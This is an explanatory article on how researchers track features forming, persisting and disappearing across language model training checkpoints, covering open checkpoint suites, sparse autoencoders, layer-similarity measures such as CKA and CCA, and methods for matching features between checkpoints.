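# How Features Appear, Persist and Disappear During Neural Network Training

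## What it means for a feature to be born, persist or die

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model starts with random weights, and training adjusts them so that it better predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. At each training step, a program feeds the network a batch of text, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. This procedure, which has many variants, is called stochastic gradient descent. A full run takes many thousands of steps.

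A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step of training. Each checkpoint is a complete working model, so researchers can load several from the same run and compare their features. Features are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as a passage being in French or a request concerning something dangerous. A feature is born at the first checkpoint where some method detects it, persists for as long as the method keeps detecting it, and dies when the method no longer does. AI safety researchers want to know when a model starts to represent deception or harm, and whether later training removes that representation. Any date they give depends on what counts as the same feature at two different checkpoints, which can reasonably be defined in more than one way.

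### Open checkpoints and the case for studying them

Before 2023, outsiders had few checkpoints to study. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists the fewest checkpoints available for any model in each popular family of language models: 30 for GPT-Neo, eight for BLOOM, two for OPT and one, the finished model, for GPT-2. The Pythia suite has 154 for every model. It includes eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, each in two versions, one trained on a public collection of text called the Pile and the other on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, all the models were trained on the same text in the same order, and anyone can look up exactly which text was used between one checkpoint and the next.

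Pythia's saving schedule recurs throughout the literature. Its checkpoints come from step 0 (the random starting weights), steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512, and then every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. The close early spacing suits the speed of early change. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a model's predictions track the frequencies of single words very early in training, then of word pairs, then of triples. Later checkpoints are much further apart. Each step uses 2,097,152 tokens, so a feature that first shows up at step 17,000 formed somewhere within the previous two billion or so tokens, and a feature that formed and disappeared between two saves won't be in any checkpoint.

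The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) took the same approach with larger models. It released *OLMo* (2024) with its training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints, of which there are more than 500 per model according to Ai2's *Open Language Model*. In November 2025, Ai2's *Olmo 3* opened up every stage of development for models of 7 and 32 billion weights, including the stages after the main training run. The newest suite, Olmicro, dates from 30 November 2026 and has five sizes, from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, and 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes it as bringing Pythia's approach to a newer generation of models, since Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. All of these models are small compared with the strongest commercial ones, whose makers do not publish checkpoints of this kind.

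The best-known argument for using such material is in Naomi Saphra's 2023 essay for The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*. Saphra argued that researchers who look only at the finished network are prone to just-so stories. They find a tidy structure and guess its purpose, but cannot tell whether the network still uses it. It may be a leftover, like the human tailbone. For example, selective neurons, which respond to a single class of input, looked like a promising way to understand a network until experiments showed that they harm performance. A later study traced them to the early phase of training. Biderman and colleagues (Saphra among them) retell that episode in their 2026 position paper, which treats a model as a snapshot of a process and sets three increasingly difficult goals: to predict a property before a run ends, to intervene during the run, and to design training that reliably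 produces the property. They accept that safety work cannot wait for theory while companies are deploying models, but respond that fixes applied after training keep proving brittle. Adapting a line from the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, Saphra told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that "nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". In the more modest 2023 essay, Saphra allows that some simple claims about a finished model need no history, and insists that causal claims need interventions because watching a run unfold cannot establish them.

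### Activations, features and superposition

When a language model processes a passage, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The list has 512 entries in the 70-million-weight Pythia model and 5,120 in the largest Pythia model. It can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, every layer adds an arrow to a running total called the residual stream, and later layers take that total as input.

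Researchers look for concepts in directions, which may run at any angle to the neuron axes. Looking in a single neuron, one entry in the list, often fails because many neurons respond strongly to several things that have no evident connection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that both predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. In practice the structure is nearly always a direction, and many published "features" have been shown to predict a concept but never tested for a causal effect.

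If features are directions, then the activations h at a token are roughly a weighted sum:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here each φ is a feature's direction and each α is its strength on that token, with most strengths at zero. Under the superposition hypothesis, there are many more features than dimensions. Their directions therefore can't all be at right angles to one another, so the features overlap slightly and interfere. The network can still work despite this interference as long as only a few features are active at once.

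Both ideas remain hypotheses. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to unrelated things even in networks with enough dimensions to represent each one separately, and that some concepts seem to occupy curved surfaces that no single direction captures. A method that can only find directions will miss the birth of any feature that isn't one.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for recovering the directions is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature strengths z:

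z = ReLU(E h + b)

where E is a matrix, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

ĥ = D z + c

Each column of D is the decoder direction of one feature, and the columns together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts both halves to minimise the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

whose first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and whose second term charges for every bit of feature strength. The constant λ sets the price.

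In a toy case with two neurons and three features, the decoder directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. The encoder uses the same directions, all offsets are zero, and λ is 0.1. If a token produces the activations (2, 0), multiplying by the encoder gives 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns this into z = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns (2, 0) exactly, so the loss is only the penalty on strength, 0.2. The strengths (3, 1, 1) would rebuild the same vector, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel, but the penalty would be 0.5, so the loss is lower with one active feature.

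When features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the encoder gives z = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The decoder then reconstructs a vector of half the correct length, and the loss is 0.35. The vector is too short because features in superposition interfere with each other.

The penalty pushes strengths down. In the toy case, a strength of 1.95 gives a slightly lower loss than the true value of 2, so a fall in measured strength between checkpoints may come from the SAE itself. Newer designs avoid this in various ways, for instance by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths at each token. Training also normally fixes the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, the SAE could halve the penalty by halving all its strengths and doubling the length of its directions, while still rebuilding the same vectors. The length of a decoder direction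 in an ordinary SAE therefore doesn't show how important a feature is or whether it has faded.

### The correspondence problem

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the checkpoint from step 16,000 and another on the checkpoint from step 17,000, and feature 512 in the first dictionary fires on legal language. Feature 512 in the second dictionary could fire on anything, because the numbering comes from the SAE's random starting point and shuffling the entries would leave the loss unchanged. According to Barez and colleagues, even SAEs trained on the same checkpoint that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half their features.

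Using one dictionary for all checkpoints solves the numbering problem but not a deeper one, which is that the model's own directions can move. The residual stream has no preferred set of axes, so if training rotated all the feature directions by the same angle, and rotated the weights that read them to match, the model would behave just as before. In the toy case, suppose everything rotates by 60 degrees between two checkpoints. A token with feature 1 at strength 2 used to produce (2, 0) and now produces (1, 1.73), which the old encoder maps to z = (1, 1, 0). A researcher would record that feature 1 had lost half its strength and that feature 2 had begun to fire on the same tokens, although what the model represents has not changed.

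Directions in real networks do not turn this neatly, and they are probably closer than this at neighbouring checkpoints, which share most of their training history. But the survey reports that a probe (a simple classifier that reads one concept from the activations) or an SAE trained at one checkpoint does perform worse when applied to another. It also reports that methods for following features through training differ mainly in how they match features between checkpoints. Some researchers train separate dictionaries and match their features afterwards, while others train a crosscoder, a single dictionary that covers several checkpoints. All of these methods need a rule for what counts as the same feature.

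### Four ways for two features to be the same

The rule can compare firing patterns, meaning the tokens on which each feature is active and how strongly, when the same text is run through both checkpoints. This method doesn't require the checkpoints to share axes, but a firing pattern can change because of the dictionary rather than the model. In absorption, for example, a general feature such as "starts with S" does not fire on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" fires instead. If this happens in one checkpoint's dictionary but not in the next, the general feature appears to shrink or grow even though the model hasn't changed.

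The rule can instead be based on direction. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It is precise and takes little compute, but it relies on the axes having kept their meaning. The survey cites work in which features keep changing direction after their meaning has settled, and stabilize only later. A strict rule about direction would count some of those features as dead.

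Causal effect is a more demanding test. The researcher deletes the feature from the activations, or adds more of it, and observes how the model's output changes. Barez and colleagues divide this test into necessity (does deletion remove the concept from the responses?), sufficiency (does activating the feature alone produce it?) and specificity (is the effect confined to that concept?). This test comes closest to answering what people want to know about safety. However, it is slow, and a negative result is ambiguous because deleting a feature may change nothing if the model also holds the concept elsewhere.

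Finally, features can be matched by their meaning as a person would describe it. A person, or another language model, reads the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a label, and two features with the same label count as the same. However, Biderman and colleagues, in the position paper, cite a finding that SAEs yield plausible-looking features even on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. A label that fits at step 1,000 is therefore weak evidence of a birth unless the same analysis finds no such feature at step 0.

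A hypothetical feature shows how these tests can give different results. At step 1,000 of a Pythia-like run, it fires on 100 tokens of a test text, all of them forms of the word "poison". Deleting it lowers the probability the model gives to words like "toxic" and "antidote" by 6 percentage points. At step 16,000, the nearest candidate also fires on 100 tokens, 90 of them the same, and deleting it has the same effect, but its direction is very different. By step 143,000, the direction has hardly changed since step 16,000, but the feature now fires on 300 tokens, including mentions of arsenic, cyanide and snake venom, and deleting it makes almost no difference to the output.

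| Criterion | Rule for "same feature" | Step 1,000 to 16,000 | Step 16,000 to 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing pattern | At least half of the tokens on which either fires are shared | 90 of 110: alive | 98 of 302: dead |
| Direction | Cosine similarity of at least 0.7 | 0.35: dead | 0.90: alive |
| Causal effect | Deletion has at least half its earlier effect | 6 points, then 6: alive | 6 points, then 0.2: dead |
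| Meaning | A reader would keep the label | "the word poison" both times: alive | now "poisonous substances": open to dispute |

A researcher who tracks firing patterns would report one feature that formed by step 1,000 and died late in training. A colleague who tracks directions would report that one feature died early and another formed by step 16,000 and survived. Both would be applying their criteria correctly. The late "death" by firing pattern looks more like growth when one reads the examples, because a feature for a word has become a feature for a category. The loss of causal effect is harder to interpret. Another feature may have taken over this one's role, or later layers may have stopped using it, in which case training has masked the concept without removing it.

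The thresholds matter as much as the criteria. With a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.3, the feature in the example never dies by direction. The result also depends on whether each checkpoint is compared with the previous one or with the first. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a turn of about 26 degrees, and four such turns in the same plane carry a direction more than 90 degrees from where it began. A feature can therefore pass every comparison between consecutive checkpoints and still fail a direct comparison between the first and last. The example is also simplified, because it has one obvious candidate at each checkpoint. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries, the best match by direction may not be the best match by firing pattern.

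### "Dead features" in a dictionary

In the literature on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a "dead" feature is a dictionary entry that never or hardly ever fires. The survey mentions a firing rate below 0.01 per cent as a possible cut-off, and says that such entries can make up 10 to 50 per cent of a poorly tuned dictionary. An entry may start in a part of the activation space that the model seldom uses, the sparsity penalty may silence it early on, or other entries may capture the common patterns first. Engineers treat dead entries as wasted capacity and often restart them partway through training, using examples that the SAE has reconstructed badly. The model under study is frozen at a single checkpoint while the SAE trains, so a dead feature in this sense does not mean that the model has lost a concept.

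The two senses are easy to confuse when each checkpoint has its own dictionary. Suppose each of two dictionaries has 10,000 entries, with 3,000 unused at the earlier checkpoint and 1,000 at the later one. The later dictionary has 2,000 more working features, which could be mistaken for 2,000 births, but better luck in training the second SAE could account for all of them. Separate dictionaries can also suggest deaths that didn't happen. A dictionary has limited room, so a rare feature may lose its entry to a pattern that does more to reduce the reconstruction error, even though the model still represents the concept. If the checkpoints share one dictionary, an entry that fires regularly on the early checkpoints and stops firing on the later ones is a reason to suspect a death in the model, though drift in the feature's direction could have the same effect.

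## Measuring how similar whole layers stay over training

Comparing whole layers avoids the problem of matching features. A researcher runs the same text through two checkpoints, collects a layer's activations from each, and calculates a single number for how similar the two sets are. The calculation takes little compute and needs no dictionary. It can show when a layer changed and by how much, but not which features changed. Every such measure is also unaffected by some kinds of change.

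### Five measures and what they ignore

Cosine similarity can also compare whole layers. The researcher takes the cosine between each token's activations at the two checkpoints, then averages over tokens. Doubling the length of every activation vector leaves the score at 1, but rotating the axes can lower it, as in the earlier toy case, where a harmless 60-degree rotation drops the score to 0.5.

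Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can compare a layer at two checkpoints even if its activations have rotated between them. It takes a weighted sum of the neurons at each checkpoint, choosing the weights to make the correlation between the two sums over the text, ρ₁, as high as possible. A second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, gives ρ₂, and so on until there are as many pairs as the smaller layer has dimensions. The score is the average of these correlations. Because the weights can take any values, the score stays the same under any invertible linear map, meaning any reversible combination of rotation, stretching and skewing.

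The plain average counts a direction that hardly varies as heavily as one that dominates the layer. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, dealt with this by first ranking each layer's directions by variance and keeping only enough of them to explain 99 per cent of the total. They then applied CCA to what was left. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one, called projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA):

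PWCCA = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + α₃ρ₃ + …

Each weight α is proportional to how much of the neurons' output the direction accounts for, and the weights add up to 1.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a measure which ignores every invertible linear map breaks down when a layer has at least as many neurons as the researcher has examples. It then gives the same score whatever the layer represents. They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. Let X hold the activations at one checkpoint, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron, and let Y hold those at the other. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

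CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent method is to make a table, for each checkpoint, of the dot products between every pair of tokens, and to measure how well the two tables agree. Rotation leaves all the dot products alone, and the bottom line cancels any overall change of scale. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score.

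| Measure | Ignores rotation? | Ignores overall scaling? | Ignores any invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | No | Yes | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if the retained directions stay the same |
| PWCCA | No | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |

PWCCA fails on rotation because its weights depend on each direction's overlap with individual neurons, which changes when the axes turn.

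CKA also depends mostly on a layer's highest-variance directions, since it weights each match by the product of the two directions' variances. Suppose a layer has one direction with variance 100 and twenty with variance 1. By the next checkpoint, the large one is unchanged, but twenty unrelated directions of the same variance have replaced the small ones. CKA is then 100² / (100² + 20), or 0.998. The CCA average is 1/21, or about 0.05, because only one of the 21 directions still matches.

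### The order in which layers settle

Raghu and colleagues compared each layer during training with the layers of the finished network. They used one convolutional and one residual network, both trained to sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Layers near the input reached their final form first and later layers followed, except for the very top ones. This led the researchers to try freeze training, in which they stopped updating the lower layers one after another as training went on. It saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

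Morcos and colleagues found the same bottom-up order in language models, though these were LSTMs, which predate the transformer, trained on two small collections of text. The order depended partly on the measure: using the plain average instead of PWCCA noticeably changed the result for the deeper model. Many of the individual correlations also kept changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. Morcos and colleagues compared the 100 directions that had settled most by halfway through training with the 100 that had settled least. The first group stayed stable for the rest of training, while the second quickly became uncorrelated with its earlier state. They called the unstable part noise, because the network could perform well before that part settled. This is reasonable if the concern is overall accuracy, but a rare concept that is important for safety may also have little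 effect on overall accuracy.

Kornblith and colleagues compared layers between trained networks, but did not follow layers through training. They mainly tested the similarity measures themselves, by training ten image networks from different random starting weights and checking whether each layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3 per cent of the time, against 15.1 per cent for the best version of SVCCA. In transformers, one version of CCA did better than linear CKA at the point most like the residual stream, scoring 95.2 per cent against 73.6. Their closest result to the question of change over training was that early layers are similar in networks trained on different image collections, while later layers are not.

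*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) repeated the test on five copies of the language model GPT-2 small. Linear CKA found the right layer 69 per cent of the time, and SVCCA 50 per cent. The paper's own method, which builds a dictionary of example tokens for each layer and measures how many entries two dictionaries share, reached 88 per cent. The paper also cites 2024 work by Martinez and colleagues, who used CKA to find the same bottom-up order in Pythia. In the paper's own test, however, only the first two layers' dictionaries settled, and not until the last third of training. The evidence for this order is therefore weaker for language models than for the image networks where Raghu and colleagues first saw it. The order also doesn't show when any particular feature formed, since a layer that settles late may contain features that formed much earlier.

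### Geometry from pretraining to post-training

More recent studies have followed language models through pretraining, the long main run on general text, and into post-training, the shorter stages that turn the result into an assistant. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, examined checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2, with between 160 million and 12 billion weights. For post-training they used Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-weight model. They took the last layer's activations at the final token of each passage and calculated the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions the layer is using:

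effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

Here p₁ is the share of the variance along the direction with the most variance, p₂ the share along the direction with the next most, and so on. Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97 per cent of the variance and the other three have 1 per cent each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

During pretraining, the loss fell steadily, but the effective rank collapsed at first, then grew two- or threefold, then shrank again. As the effective rank grew in the Pythia models, their predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came during the later contraction. In Tülu's post-training, the effective rank rose while the model learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and from pairs of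 better and worse answers (direct preference optimization). It fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. Effective rank also doesn't measure which directions a layer uses, so it would stay the same if training replaced every one of them with a new direction of the same variance.

Li and colleagues then removed directions and tested the models on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Without its ten largest directions, OLMo-2 7B still scored 96.6 per cent, down from 97.0. With only those ten, it scored 15.5 per cent, and with only the largest fifty, it scored 30.8. Raghu and colleagues had found that 25 well-chosen directions out of 512 were nearly enough for CIFAR-10, but sorting pictures into ten classes requires far fewer distinctions than answering questions in English. Cosine and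 CKA both depend heavily on the largest directions, so they mostly measure a part of the activations that these models hardly needed, at least on this test.

The same weakness affects a recent CKA result. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studied mid-training, an extra round of training on about 27 billion tokens rich in maths, code and science, and the reinforcement learning that followed it. Mid-training changed over 90 per cent of the weights, and its effect on the representations varied from model to model. Reinforcement learning changed about 5 per cent, and CKA before and after it stayed above 0.998 in all three models tested, on three kinds of input. Yet when mid-training had included science, reinforcement learning raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, by 17 to 28 points. Because so few weights changed, most features were probably not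 replaced. But the CKA score alone isn't enough to show this, because CKA was also 0.998 in the earlier example, where twenty of the twenty-one directions were replaced.

Several studies have found that fine-tuning changes the upper layers most. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) cites 2020 work by Merchant and colleagues in which fine-tuning mainly changed the top layers of BERT, an early transformer. In *SliceFine* (2025), the upper layers drifted on tests of sentiment and grammar but stayed close to the original on paraphrase detection. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), the middle and final layers drifted most in versions of Llama-8B trained to score answers. Among the versions trained with a penalty on drift, the one that drifted least did not perform best.

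Measured similarity also depends on which tokens are compared. *Represented but misread* (2026) used probes and found that post-training left the representation over a passage of text almost unchanged but reorganised it at the position where the model forms its answer. An average over all tokens could easily miss that change.

High scores also need a baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 models on 800 problems and found that untrained models resembled one another more than trained ones did, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore came from the models' shared design. *Logic Before Language* (2026) found that many layers within a single model looked alike at early checkpoints and separated into distinct blocks only later, so a high score between two early checkpoints may mean only that neither has learned much yet.

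Whole-layer scores are still useful for choosing which checkpoints to study feature by feature. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) chose its checkpoints using the correlation between middle-layer activations at every pair of checkpoints, along with accuracy on a task.

### The same activations through a frozen dictionary

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, measured the same activations both as whole vectors and as features. Chopra fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model with 26 layers, one each on MultiNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), GSM8K (school maths problems), WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) and tool calling (writing structured function calls). The tool-calling run used 50 training examples, and the other three used 2,000 each.

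Every 400 examples, Chopra paused training and ran a fixed set of test examples through the model. One comparison was the average cosine between the new activations and the original ones. For the other, Chopra passed both sets through an SAE that Google had trained on the original model, and took the cosine between the two lists of feature strengths. The SAE stayed frozen throughout. These are the results at the end of training, with a dictionary of about 262,000 entries:

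| Task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, feature strengths | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, feature strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.509 rather than 0.557 for MultiNLI at layer 22, without naming a dictionary size.)

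Even at a cosine of 0.96, two activation vectors are about 16 degrees apart. If both have length 1, the distance between their tips is √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or about 0.28. This is more than a quarter of their length, which is enough to switch many weak features on or off. The SAEs in this study make such switches abrupt, because they output zero for any feature below a learned threshold and the full strength for any feature above it.

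Suppose the threshold is 0.10 for every feature and the features' directions are all at right angles. One feature has a strength of 0.60, thirty have a strength of 0.12, and twenty have a strength of 0.09, which the SAE sets to zero because it is below the threshold. Fine-tuning then lowers twenty of the thirty to 0.09 and raises the twenty that were at 0.09 to 0.12. No strength changes by more than 0.03, and the cosine between the activations before and after fine-tuning is 0.98. The cosine between the strengths after thresholding is only 0.64, and a researcher would count twenty births and twenty deaths.

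As Chopra argues, a high cosine between activations can hide a lot of turnover. But many tiny shifts near the threshold may also produce a low cosine between feature strengths. A test could distinguish these explanations by moving the original activations the same distance in random directions and measuring how much the cosine between feature strengths falls, but the study does not include one.

Chopra is right that any change in the SAE's output reflects a real shift in the model's representation, because the SAE cannot adapt. But the shift could be drift, as in the rotated toy case, rather than turnover. Training a new dictionary on the fine-tuned model would allow for rotation, but the retraining itself would introduce false turnover. A test that needs less compute would be to find the single rotation that best aligns the new activations with the old ones, using the formula given by Kornblith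 and colleagues, and apply it to activations from fresh text before passing them to the frozen SAE. If the feature strengths recovered, a shared rotation would explain most of the fall. If they didn't, the cause could be real turnover or features that had each drifted in a different direction.

Google had already instruction-tuned the starting model, so the numbers measure change during a second round of fine-tuning, not the change from a raw pretrained model to an assistant. The test sets were small, with 100 examples for three of the tasks and 13 for tool calling. That is enough to distinguish an average of 0.96 from one of 0.56, but not to track features that rarely fire. Chopra reports no repeat runs, so it is unclear how much the figures vary from run to run.

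The study's conclusion about safety training is less well supported. Chopra reports that WildJailbreak was the only task to disrupt more features at layer 7 than at layer 22, by 30 to 10, and infers that safety training works unusually early in the network. Chopra identified the main directions in which the activations had moved, shifted the original activations along each one, and selected the directions that switched unusually many features on or off. Chopra then kept the ten most affected features for each selected direction, so every total is ten times the number of directions, and "30 to 10" means three directions against one. In the table, feature strengths on WildJailbreak changed much more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as they did on the other tasks, which suggests the opposite conclusion.

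## A separate dictionary for each checkpoint

With Chopra's frozen SAE, a feature that had changed direction looked much like one that had disappeared. Training a new SAE on each checkpoint avoids this problem because each SAE learns the directions the model uses at that point, but feature numbers no longer carry over from one dictionary to the next. To link the dictionaries, some researchers start each SAE from the weights of the previous one, so that an entry keeps its number while its direction adjusts. Others train every SAE independently and match the features afterwards.

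### Starting each SAE from the previous one

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) took the first approach in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* and named it SAE-Track. Their main experiment used layer 4 of Pythia-410M. They trained an SAE from random weights on the step-0 checkpoint, using 300 million tokens. They then started each later SAE from a copy of the previous one's weights, which is called a warm start, and trained it on the next checkpoint in the series. They trained the first four copies on 5 million tokens each and the later ones on 15 million. The series includes every saved checkpoint up to step 23,000 and every fifth one after that.

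The method relies on activations changing gradually, and Xu and colleagues derive a bound on how fast they can change. Suppose the gradient's length never exceeds G, and a layer's activations move at most L times as far as the weights do. Then one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the activations by at most ηLG. Later checkpoints in the series are 5,000 steps apart, so the bound on movement between them is 5,000 times as large.

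To see what the entries meant, the researchers sampled 256 of them and read the passages on which each fired most strongly at successive checkpoints. They distinguished token-level features, which fire on one particular token such as "century", from concept-level features, which fire on a range of related tokens. One concept-level feature, for user authentication, covers both "authentication" and the piece of code "getRole()". The histories followed three patterns:

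- **Maintaining:** a token-level feature keeps firing on the same token throughout.
- **Shifting:** a feature for one token moves to a different token, or to a broader concept.
- **Grouping:** a feature that fires on an incoherent mixture comes to fire on one token or concept.

Some changes were subtler. At step 0, one feature fired on the word "firm" in any sense, as in "a firm threat" or "an oil firm". By the end of training, its strongest examples all referred to companies, mostly law firms.

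Token-level features were present from step 0, before any training. Every occurrence of a token enters the network as the same vector, and the residual stream carries that vector up through the layers, so all the occurrences of "century" have similar activations even when the weights are random. An SAE will find a "century" feature in such a network, so the feature's presence isn't evidence that the model learned it during training.

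### Measuring how a feature forms

Reading examples is slow and subjective, so Xu and colleagues also defined a progress measure. For feature i, they take the 25 tokens (each in its own passage) on which the feature fires most strongly at the final checkpoint. They run the same passages through checkpoint t and calculate

Mᵢ(t) = S(top tokens, t) − S(random tokens, t)

where S is the average cosine similarity between every pair of activations in the set. With 25 tokens there are 300 pairs. If the top tokens for a legal-language feature have an average cosine of 0.35 at step 1,000, and random tokens have 0.30, the measure is 0.05. If the figures are 0.80 and 0.25 at the end, it has risen to 0.55.

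The measure was high from the start for token-level features. For concept-level features, it started low, rose mostly smoothly, and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues conclude that features form gradually. But an average over 300 pairs would also rise smoothly if each token joined the group abruptly at a different time, so the curves are weaker evidence that individual tokens join gradually.

This measure hardly depends on the warm starts, because the final SAE picks the tokens and everything else comes from the model's own activations. (A second version, which compares lists of feature strengths, does use the SAE at each checkpoint.) But because the tokens are picked at the final checkpoint, the measure only covers features that exist at the end. It can show when those features formed, but it would miss a feature that formed at step 5,000 and vanished by step 50,000.

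It can also fail outright. Early in the training of one GPT-2 model, nearly all activations pointed the same way, so the average cosine between random tokens approached 1. The subtraction then left almost nothing for any feature, and to someone who looked only at M, every feature would have appeared to vanish and come back.

Finally, the researchers compared each entry's decoder direction over the course of training with its final direction, using cosine similarity. Most directions changed a lot. Many kept changing after the feature's meaning had settled, and stopped only late in training. Xu and colleagues interpret this as each feature moving toward its own final direction. However, a rotation of the whole layer would produce similar curves, and the researchers do not distinguish between the two explanations.

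### Does the warm start create the continuity?

An inherited entry may keep its meaning either because the model kept the feature or because 15 million tokens of further training were too few to change the entry.

Xu and colleagues ran a control they call reverse tracking, in which they began with the final SAE and trained each successive copy on an earlier checkpoint. The progress curves and the alignment of directions came out much the same. This addresses the concern that early features fill up the dictionary and leave no room for later ones. It doesn't rule out warm starts as the source of the continuity, since every SAE in the backward series also started from its neighbour's weights, which could create continuity in either direction.

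They also trained an SAE from scratch on the final checkpoint and found that its loss and sparsity were similar to the inherited one's. However, two SAEs can have the same scores and quite different dictionary entries.

There is some evidence that SAEs share more features when they start from the same weights. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compared SAEs trained on about 200 million activations from the same model. Between SAEs with different random starting weights, about 20 per cent of features had a partner with a cosine above 0.9. This rose to 30 per cent between two SAEs that had the same random starting weights but saw the data in a different order. A warm start probably has a larger effect, because it begins with features that are already trained and leaves much less training to change them.

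A better control would transfer an SAE to a separately trained model. Xu and colleagues studied GPT-2 models from a Stanford project that trained five separate copies at each size. One could train an SAE on the first copy, continue its training on the second for 15 million tokens, and count how many entries still fire on the same tokens. Any continuity beyond what two independent SAEs share would then come from starting with the SAE weights learned on the first copy.

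Xu and colleagues describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying dynamics and say it does not enforce strict tracking. They list several reasons why nobody can follow every early feature to the end of training, including that features merge and that an SAE picks from a larger pool of possible features. Their progress measure is more reliable than the claim that a particular entry "shifted" from one meaning to another, since the model may have had both features all along while the SAE's entry moved from one to the other.

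### Training independently and matching afterwards

Training a separate SAE from scratch on each checkpoint avoids the problem of inheritance. To compare two checkpoints, the researcher runs the same text through both, records every feature's strength on every token, and calculates the correlation r between the strengths of each old feature and each new one. An algorithm then pairs old features with new ones, and the researcher rejects any pair whose correlation falls below a threshold. Unmatched old features count as deaths and unmatched new features as births.

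The usual algorithm is Hungarian matching, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955 for assigning workers to jobs. It finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Suppose the old dictionary contains features A and B, the new one contains X and Y, and the correlations are as follows:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Matching the most similar pair first gives A–X, which leaves B with Y at 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, B is recorded as dying and Y as being born. Hungarian matching instead pairs A with Y and B with X, because 0.7 + 0.7 is more than 0.9 + 0.1, so both features survive. But if A really became X, its closest match, the record now follows the wrong feature, and the mistake carries into later comparisons.

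A one-to-one rule also handles splitting poorly. If a feature for "court" divides into one for law courts and one for tennis courts, only one of them can continue the old feature, and the other must count as a birth. A looser rule matches each feature to the most similar one, even if that one already has a match. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tried both rules on pairs of SAEs, comparing directions rather than firing patterns, and the two sets of matched features overlapped by about 98 per cent. The choice of rule may therefore matter less than the threshold.

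*Sparse Features Through Time*, Inglis's four-week project on a 2024 AI alignment course, was an early attempt at matching. Inglis compared SAEs trained on various checkpoints of Pythia-70M and reported that their features could be matched, with simpler ones appearing earlier than complex ones. Inglis was motivated by safety and hoped that such work would eventually help show how likely a model is to become deceptive during training.

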